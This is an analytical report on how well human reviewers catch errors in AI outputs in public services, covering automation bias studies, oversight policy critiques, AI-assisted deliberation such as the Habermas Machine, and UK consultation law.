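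Beck and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss more AI errors when disagreeing takes more work. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States to check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Reviewing theme mappings is a similar task, since the answer is on the page and the reviewer only has to compare. Participants randomly assigned to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. The strongest predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

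This matters for the design of review software. In Consult's trials, accepting the tool's labels took less work than changing them. CAT's users have to justify the themes they keep as well as those they change. This seems better, although adding a missing theme still takes more work than overlooking it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. This discourages careless changes but, judging by Beck and colleagues' evidence, it probably also discourages some necessary ones.

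### What the output leaves out

Clinicians who check AI-drafted notes have the same difficulty with omissions as the official in the transit case. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

Measurements do not clearly show that reviewers miss omissions more often than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But a message to one patient is short, and a physician has a good idea of what it should contain. An official reviewing a summary of 10,000 comments would need to read many of them to know what the summary should contain.

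AI reviewers seem especially likely to miss omissions, which matters if a department wants to use a second model to check the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes, and none of the five types of remedy it tested restored usable detection. A second model could help a department find wrong labels, but it is less likely to find the neighbourhood's lost objection.

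### Losing the skill needed to check

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better or faster, and then ask the people it replaced to supervise it. Those people have a harder job than before and less practice at it.

An analyst who has sorted thousands of responses by hand has a sense of which points people tend to bury in a long complaint and when two similar comments mean different things. An official who has only ever reviewed a tool's output may never develop that sense. The radiologists' results fit this concern, since experience protected them to some extent, but the results do not show that using AI causes skill to decline. Evidence on language models specifically is still limited. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, warns that trainees may lose the habit of generating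 their own diagnoses, but it bases this warning largely on opinion pieces and surveys. Skills also fade slowly, so a pilot lasting a few months would be unlikely to detect the loss. The officials who tested Consult and CAT had learned their work before the tools existed, and their successors may not perform as well.

### Green's critique of human oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, used much of the earlier research to criticise public policy. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world calling for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Another 14 emphasised that officials must remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement,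 but none defined it precisely.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws, the first being that people cannot do the job the policies give them. It is easy to satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person approve them without scrutiny. People who have discretion use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode risk scores, but often to detain people whom the scores recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

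The policies that asked for "meaningful" oversight expected reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that any of these is an effective safeguard. Reviewers who can disagree often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and in one study people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

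The second flaw is that requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not resolve the doubts about its quality.

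Oversight requirements also draw attention away from the people who chose the tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who had used the system, even though the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that agencies should have to justify a tool, and any human oversight of it, before they adopt it.

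The argument about legitimacy seems to apply to consultation tools with little change. An assurance that "a human expert remains responsible" could make an untested tool acceptable. The argument about ability applies less fully, because most of Green's cases involve predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when making the decision. A reviewer can check a theme label, though, by opening the response and seeing whether the label fits. Green also calls the best achievable level of human oversight an open empirical question.

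### Experiments with officials and professionals

In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm. They were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference. The researchers did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

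In a larger experiment on the same problem, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

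The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. The advice still changed the outcome. People deciding alone slightly favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the discriminatory AI.

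So reviewers can reject much of a tool's advice and still pass on its bias. This is a problem for regulators who treat frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review. European data protection guidance, for example, warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. The professionals in this experiment disagreed often enough to pass such a test. In later interviews, some asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which they normally received.

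In a more recent experiment at the University of Washington, people imitated the AI more closely. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a 2025 trade press report, 528 people screened applicants for 16 types of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was only moderate.

The choice of participants and tasks may explain some of these differences. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. All four that found no automation bias had used experts on tasks that resembled their own jobs, and where similar studies did find it, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that online workers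 had little reason to check properly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and a policy official with thousands of labels to approve may end up working much like an online worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, also concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

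### When review helped

Some of the results in medicine are much better than Green's survey would suggest. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial that *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports, pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. They went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of cases and lost accuracy in only 0.6%. (The second figure is a share of all cases. The AI was usually right, so the pathologists had few opportunities to adopt an error.)

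Results with language models are also positive on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one. But physicians were more likely to follow the model when its answer came with a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Those who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. More worryingly, those who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time when the advice came with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The researchers do not seem to have assigned citations at random, so the cited answers may have been more persuasive for other reasons.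 Still, the example responses that Consult shows beside each theme could have a similar effect.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in working clinics, found no sign that doctors simply copied the AI. The chatbot prepared material about patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers did little better than chance at telling from the specialists' notes which consultations had used the chatbot.

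In these cases, the reviewer generally had a source of knowledge independent of the AI. A clinician checking a note can remember the consultation, a pathologist can examine the slide, and a specialist can question the patient. All of them were also doing work they had trained for, one case at a time. An official who receives a summary of 10,000 comments has much less to check it against, unless they have first read a good sample of the comments. CAT's procedure, in which users read a random sample alongside the themes, is closer to these favourable conditions than a dashboard of sorted responses. It would be closer still if users read the sample and noted their own themes before seeing CAT's.

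*AI Consilium* notes that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and in an earlier one on treatment decisions, doctors working with an AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone. The doctors still serve a purpose, since a patient can question a doctor and a medical board can discipline one. But better results from a human and an AI together are weak evidence that the human is catching the AI's errors, because the improvement may come from the AI alone.

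### When the tool improves and the reviewer gets worse

Most of the causes above become stronger as a tool becomes more accurate. As errors become rarer, reviewers trust the tool more, and the time spent checking is harder to justify. In an invented example, a department uses a tool to produce 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer spends one minute checking each. At first 10% of the outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. The department later adopts a better tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches a tenth of the errors.

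| | First tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 outputs | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 50% | 10% |
| Errors fixed | 500 | 20 |
| Errors remaining | 500 | 180 |
| Reviewer's time per error fixed | 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The public is better off with the second tool, because 98.2% of the outputs are correct after review, up from 95% with the first. But the reviewer's signature means less. Review halved the number of errors with the first tool, but removed only a tenth of them with the second, raising the share of correct outputs from 98% to 98.2%. If one of the 180 remaining errors causes harm, a forum will find that the output was signed by someone who had only a one in ten chance of noticing the error.

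The example also assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct output to a wrong one, which Green's evidence on overrides gives reason to doubt. If the reviewer wrongly changes 0.5% of the better tool's 9,800 correct outputs, that creates 49 new errors, more than twice the 20 that review fixed, and the department would have done better without review. With the first tool, the reviewer could wrongly change up to 5.6% of the correct outputs before review added more errors than it removed.

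A department could easily fail to notice that reviewers are missing errors, because it sees only the number of corrections. Twenty corrections in 10,000 outputs might mean that the tool made 200 errors and the reviewer missed 180, or that it made 20 and the reviewer caught them all. The records look the same in both cases, and people are likely to prefer the second interpretation. To tell the cases apart, the department needs to measure detection separately, for example by planting errors or running a blind comparison on a sample. Planting errors might also keep reviewers more alert, since they would know there was something to find.

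### Reviewing AI output in UK councils

Interviews with people in and around UK public services suggest that many reviewers work in conditions that make it harder to catch AI errors. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists between June and August 2025, focusing particularly on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Participants said that public servants tended to trust AI outputs too readily. They also described staff using ChatGPT secretly and without formal training, and an AI policy that one of them called "long winded" and "buried somewhere". A sample of 17, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, cannot establish how common these problems are.

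One participant described a near miss in which a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan. The account is second-hand, but it is a clear case of review working as intended. The error was large, and the social worker was reviewing a single case that they probably knew well. Near misses also make review look more reliable than it is, because people hear about the errors that reviewers caught, while a reviewer who approves an equally wrong summary without reading it has no error to report.

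Social workers disagree about how much checking their role requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK institute that studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools, as Local Government Lawyer reported in 2026. *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Probation Institute's summary of the findings, reports that the social workers assumed full responsibility for the tools, but their views of how accurate the tools were and what having a human in the loop involved varied significantly. Two social workers could therefore sign similar records after very different amounts of checking, and a reader could not tell which record had been checked more.

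Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study were less sure who was responsible. They described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or capability to act. Councils also depend on a few large suppliers, and one participant said councils that report a problem have no guarantee of a timely fix. A council officer who notices a tool repeating a mistake may be able to correct each output by hand but not prevent the mistake from recurring.

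## Human facilitators and AI in live deliberation

An official who doubts a consultation summary can put it aside and read more of the responses, but a facilitator in a mini-public has to act while people are still talking. If the group ignores someone for an hour, correcting the record the next day will not restore that person's missed chance to be heard.

### What a facilitator answers for

A facilitator has to divide speaking time fairly, keep an accurate record, stay neutral on the issue and leave the conclusions to the group. Neutrality can be strict. Under a one-page guide from Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, moderators do not express opinions, add outside information or even correct false statements. The guide is for Deliberative Polls, in which organisers survey a representative sample before and after discussion and participants don't have to reach agreement. A citizens'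 assembly has to write recommendations, so its facilitators must also help the group settle on a text without supplying the content.

Speaking time can be fair without being equal. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, points out in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026) that some people need longer to make a point, and that an introvert may listen for most of a session and speak only near the end. It describes a good facilitator as someone who manages the time while also drawing out quiet people, leaving room for silence and watching for distress.

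Facilitators answer mainly to the commissioning body, which can question them and decline to hire them again. Participants can object on the spot, complain or leave, but they can do little else. When software does part of the job, the commissioning body can still question the facilitator, but the answers will be useful only if the facilitator saw what the software did and could have stopped it.

### Flagging abuse and prompting speakers

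The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people with no moderator in the room. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that much of the platform is ordinary software. A participant clicks a button to speak, joins a queue that everyone can see, and gets 45 seconds. During the discussion, AI transcribes speech, estimates whether each contribution is toxic or off-topic, and tracks which arguments the group has covered.

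The platform polls the other people in the room when a transcript gets a high toxicity score or triggers a word filter, or when a participant reports someone as abusive or off-topic. It then sends the result to human supervisors as a flag, whichever way the room voted. An administrator can enter the room invisibly, read the transcript and play back the recording. They can then message the participant, stop them from speaking for a while, or block them altogether.

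In Baum and Laux's terms, the administrator is a switch, because the conversation continues unless they step in. They can step in only after the target of an offensive remark has heard it, and they have to know that something is wrong. Most deliberations have a few administrators, and the largest so far had 7,863 participants in 890 rooms over four sessions. At close to that size, administrators can listen to only a small fraction of the rooms and depend on flags for the rest. Politely worded condescension probably won't trigger a toxicity filter, so another participant would have to report it, whereas a facilitator at the table might notice it themselves.

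The platform also prompts people to speak. It sends everyone a message after 20 seconds of silence, and typically sends a private one to anybody who has not spoken for three minutes. Some messages quote the agenda argument that the group has discussed least. The organisers have vetted these arguments, which protects neutrality better than having a model generate them, but a prompt can never include an objection that the organisers left off the agenda. Administrators can send extra prompts during a session, but they can rewrite the standard texts only beforehand, because the platform typically locks the setup an hour before the start.

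The platform limits every speaking turn to 45 seconds, but people can rejoin the queue, so DemocracyNext is not quite accurate in criticising it for giving all participants the same amount of speaking time. After early tests, the designers chose this queue over a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder for participants to understand. The criticism does apply to the turn limit, since 45 seconds is not long for someone telling a painful personal story to strangers.

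There is some evidence that groups can manage without a human moderator. Gelauff and colleagues describe a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to in-person groups with a human moderator, ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three settings. An audio-only trial in Nepal mostly supported this result. However, a group's opinions could shift just as much if two confident people did most of the talking, so these results are little evidence that the platform performs a facilitator's other duties equally well.

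### Transcripts and summaries

Transcription and translation are the least controversial uses of AI in a mini-public. DemocracyNext sees almost no downside to them, because they save time without taking over any thinking that participants would learn from. A facilitator who does not have to take notes can also pay more attention to the group. On the Stanford platform, a supervisor can check a doubtful passage against the audio, but a facilitator watching live captions in a language they don't speak can't do this and must rely on participants to point out errors.

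Summaries require more judgement. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each participant received an AI summary in their own language, after a facilitator had reviewed it. The facilitator had heard the discussion and so was in a fairly good position to catch errors, but would still need help with any of the seven languages they could not read.

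A summary can be accurate and still weaken the group's ownership of its conclusions. Facilitators told DemocracyNext that the group loses energy when AI takes over grouping ideas into themes, which one facilitator called "the heart of the process". DemocracyNext therefore prefers AI summaries that participants can question and rewrite.

The Stanford platform leaves more of this work to participants. Each group usually ends by choosing two questions for a panel of experts. Participants write the questions, rank them, suggest improvements and vote, and the original author makes any edits. Software then combines the questions from all the rooms. The administrator decides whether the software may write new questions or only select from those submitted. If it only selects, every question that reaches the panel has an author who can explain what they meant.

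### Engaged California

Engaged California is a state programme that asks residents for their views on policy and uses AI to organise the replies. *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, describes how staff checked the AI's work in a 2025 exercise on government efficiency. Over ten weeks, 1,469 state employees left 2,477 comments. As comments arrived, staff could ask a language model questions about them, such as which themes were coming up that week.

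After the exercise closed, researchers sorted a random sample of comments by hand to build the initial list of categories. AI then applied the categories to the rest. Data engineers compared its labels with the researchers' labels, checked random samples, and looked for themes that the AI had applied too often. Having researchers draft the categories first avoids the anchoring risk that officials face with Consult and CAT.

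The checks showed that the model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify. Staff added detail to the prompt and labelled the remaining difficult cases by hand. An error like this is easier to spot than a single missing subtheme because the results look absurd.

Staff also dropped their plan to rank the employees' top solutions and published themes instead, because the comments were too long and layered for them to count solutions reliably. This decision may have been the most valuable human contribution, since a model told to produce a ranking would probably have produced one anyway. The office keeps its prompts and a record of the model versions it used. The raw data is also open to independent analysis, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* (2026), so an outside body could check the work without relying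 on the office's account.

In 2026 the programme opened to all residents, with a questionnaire about AI and work that ran from May to July. The office then planned virtual, facilitated discussions in small groups of volunteers chosen by lottery, according to *California wants to hear from you*. More than 2,700 people took part in the round, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the resulting report in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists holding AI companies accountable for harm among the three themes with the strongest support. An executive order from May tells state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable".

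Staff in the employees' exercise did most of their checking after comments closed, and could rerun the model when they found a problem. In a live discussion, the group may have moved on before anyone notices an error.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that writes the group's conclusion for it. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept. The steps are as follows:

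1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to generate many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and selects the statements that do best.
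5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's draft.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the draft. The system uses the critiques to generate revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the winning draft and the winning revision.

The simulated election compares candidate statements two at a time. Suppose the system predicts that two of five people would rank "lower the voting age" first, "keep it for now but review it" second and "keep it" last. Two others would rank them in the opposite order, and the fifth would put the review first. The review beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first. So the system can find a statement that most people accept even when few would have chosen it, and it favours compromise by design.

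The experiments had no facilitator, so the participants were the only human check. In a real assembly, a facilitator could read the opinions and hold back a bad statement before the group saw it. They could also compare the predicted rankings with the real ones to see whether the system had misjudged anyone. With five opinions of about 65 words each, these checks would take a few minutes. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer models could let hundreds of people deliberate together. At that size, the facilitator would be in the same position as an official with a consultation summary.

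### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. The comparison with human mediators used 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote statements for the other five. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

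A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view, which are the qualities closest to a facilitator's duties.

In further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft about two-thirds of the time. Groups also became less divided, as the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of members widened by about eight percentage points on average. Another 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. The method may matter more than the AI, though, because opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

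The revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the weight of their position rose from 0.29 in the first drafts to 0.36 after the critiques. But the researchers measured only where a statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, so a statement could score well and still leave out the minority's reasons. If the residents in the transit case had used the system, the final statement might have included their opposition to the plan but omitted their point about the neighbourhood's buses.

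Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people demographically representative of the UK, in three weekly sessions in 2023. They called this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert testimony. The results were similar. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

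The system behind these results used Chinchilla, a model far behind current ones, and a newer model would probably write better statements. The main criticisms would still apply, because they concern what the experiment measured and what deliberation is for.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, accepts the statistical findings but doubts that the procedure counts as deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, Sætra objects that participants never interacted with each other and that the researchers did not measure respect, trust or empathy between them. Sætra also worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal that structures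 deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what a system optimises already builds in a view of what deliberation should achieve.

Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this by suggesting that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree with each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) similarly defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. Such a statement could help a group see what it still has to settle, but a minister may read it as evidence that the group agreed.

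### Who is the author of the group's statement?

The Habermas Machine's model generated each group statement from the members' opinions, and the researchers decided what the model should aim for. The members then ranked, criticised and endorsed the statements but did not write them.

By adopting a text, people can become responsible for it even if they did not write it, and this happens often. A committee does this when it approves its secretary's draft, and an official does it by signing a summary. A deliberating group can likewise become responsible for a statement written by an AI, provided that its members understood the text and were free to change or reject it.

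The experiments met this condition only partly. Participants could criticise the draft once, and then they chose between two statements that the machine had written. When asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%, so presenting the statement as what every member thinks would be misleading. Weinberg similarly warns that a participant may find that an AI summary describes a consensus they never agreed to.

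A secretary who drafts a group's statement can explain why it mentions schools but not cost. When an AI drafts it, the members who adopt it can explain only why they accepted the wording. The facilitator can describe the procedure and show which opinions and critiques went into the statement, and that explanation may be enough for a modest statement of common ground. For a recommendation that a government will act on, it seems safer to have participants go through the wording together, vote on it and record any dissent, so that someone can defend each part.

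AI can help people find words without taking authorship away from them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Participants' policy positions did not change. A person still chose to send each message and could be asked about it. DemocracyNext would probably object if the assistant did most of the writing, since it argues that people learn to give reasons by having to find them.

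### Willingness to take part

People may be less willing to join a discussion if they know AI will help run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data in February 2025.

Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising content, checking facts, detecting disruption and translating. For each respondent, the researchers randomly assigned three of these to AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part. They also answered five questions about quality, such as whether the process would be fair and whether people like them would find it hard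 to be heard.

Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw more risks.

The respondents to the German survey reacted to short descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after trying a well-run discussion. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, and many endorsed them. But those participants had already agreed to take part, whereas the survey measured people's willingness to do so.

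This matters a lot for mini-publics, because their claim to speak for the wider public depends on who accepts the invitation. Organisers usually correct for differences in age, gender and education. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the new divide does not follow these lines, so a group could look representative and still contain too few people who distrust AI. The problem would be worst in a discussion about AI itself, such as California's in 2026. Organisers could reduce it by asking about attitudes to AI during recruitment, or by offering some groups with only human facilitators.

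### Consistency, reach and facilitators' skills

The best argument for AI facilitation is that there are too few good facilitators. DemocracyNext accepts that this shortage limits the spread of deliberation, and that even well-trained facilitators miss things. The largest deliberation on the Stanford platform covered 32 countries and 19 languages, and human moderation would have required a great many trained people. Online discussion also makes it easier for carers and people with limited mobility to take part, but it can exclude people who lack a quiet room or confidence with technology.

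Software also applies the same rules in every room, whereas human facilitators may differ in how long they let a confident speaker talk. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, a study in Afghanistan, suggests that automated participants can help people who would otherwise say less. But a poor rule or a biased model affects every room that uses it, so its effects spread further than those of a poor facilitator at one table. Consistency is therefore an advantage only if someone tests the rules on different kinds of people and can change any that do harm.

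The case against AI facilitation is strongest where a facilitator has to respond to a particular person. DemocracyNext asks how an AI would handle someone who bursts into tears and needs time to recover, which it says is fairly common in deliberation. A human facilitator might call a break, sit with them, or ask the group to wait. A rule that sends a prompt after three minutes of silence would be wrong here. The Stanford team also acknowledges that it has not managed to reproduce online the friendships people form over coffee and shared meals. Newer models may well get better at recognising distress, but the AI penalty suggests that many participants would still care whether a person is responding to them.

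The effect on facilitators' skills is less certain. DemocracyNext uses David Krakauer's distinction between tools that leave people more capable after the tool is gone and tools that leave them less capable. A private reminder that somebody has not spoken might teach a new facilitator to notice this, while a system that runs the whole discussion gives them no practice. This is plausible, but DemocracyNext acknowledges that many of these tools have not been tested for their effect on skills. Its evidence comes mostly from other tasks. In one study, for example, people did worse at mathematics and reading comprehension once ten minutes of AI help had ended. *Facilitation in the AI Era*, a report by Google's Jigsaw unit, which consulted facilitators, also favours tools that support facilitators over tools that replace them.

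DemocracyNext complicates the case for human facilitators by arguing that a professional who does all the work can also leave a group unable to run its own discussions. The Stanford team likewise designed the platform so that groups would take charge of the conversation and not defer to a moderator. That requires participants to learn to share time and draw each other out, rather than have the queue do it for them. Organisers could test whether they have learned to by switching off the queue and the prompts for the last session and seeing whether the quieter members still get to speak.

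Even a platform that works well needs supervisors who know when to step in. Organisers can now recruit people who have facilitated many groups in person and recognise trouble from a transcript or a few seconds of video. If organisers stop using human facilitators for ordinary groups, fewer people will gain that experience, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Organisers who rely on AI moderation would therefore be wise to keep some human-led groups and have their supervisors take turns running them.

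## Legal duties of public bodies that rely on AI

A facilitator answers mainly to the body that commissioned the discussion, but a minister or council that decides after hearing the public may also have to answer to a court. In judicial review, the UK procedure for challenging public decisions, judges ask whether the decision-maker had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, took the right things into account and stayed within the range of reasonable decisions. They do not normally ask whether the decision was a good one. An AI summary matters here because it may be all the decision-maker knows about what the public said.

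We found no 2026 judgment on the use of AI in a consultation, though one may exist. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), barristers' slides from June, lists recent cases involving AI, none of which concerns a consultation. New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports a ruling that upheld police use of live facial recognition, which raises different questions. For now, the best guide is what courts have said about summaries written by people.

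### The Gunning principles

In England, a public body's duty to consult people before adopting a measure that affects them usually comes from a statute, or from a promise or established practice of consulting. The common law imposes no general duty to consult. The leading case on what the duty requires is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey had to replace a national benefit that helped poorer residents pay council tax, and central government had cut the funding by about 10%. The council proposed to pass the shortfall on to claimants. The consultation document it sent to the 36,000 households receiving the benefit did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves.

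The court endorsed four requirements, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
3. It must give people adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its final decision.

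Haringey broke the second requirement by presenting the cut in support as inevitable, although 58% of English councils had absorbed some or all of the shortfall in other ways.

When officials use a language model to draft a consultation paper, the draft can read well but omit the alternatives that the department rejected. That omission can make the whole consultation unlawful, though it does not always. Lord Reed, one of the judges, explained that unless the statute settles the matter, this depends on whether people need to know about the alternatives to express a meaningful view.

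In *Public Consultation*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Thomas-Symonds (2026) explains that the UK government is also using AI tools to identify statutory requirements to consult, while decisions remain with ministers. If Parliament repeals some of these requirements, fewer decisions will need a consultation. But the Court of Appeal held in *Coughlan* that a public body that chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required it to consult.

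### Conscientious consideration

The fourth principle is the one an AI summary puts at risk. The High Court's *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025) brings together the case law on what this principle requires. A campaign group argued that the transport secretary had ignored its case for reducing car use when adopting a planning policy for major roads and railways. The group lost because the judge found that wider transport strategy was outside the consultation's scope and that the government had in any case considered the group's arguments and disagreed with them.

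Under the test the judge applied, a minister must consider the majority view but doesn't have to follow it. The minister doesn't have to consider every detail or reply to every point, although there should be evidence that someone considered the important ones. The minister must know enough that nothing legally necessary is left out, but need not know everything relevant. A claimant who complains of an omission must show that no reasonable decision-maker would have failed to consider the point.

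A decision-maker may therefore rely on a summary. Haringey's councillors had a report with a long analysis of about 1,300 responses, including many quotations, and the Supreme Court objected to the consultation document rather than the report. The law firm Pinsent Masons applies the same reasoning to AI in *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review*. It accepts that decision-makers need not read thousands of responses themselves, but advises that an AI summary must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points.

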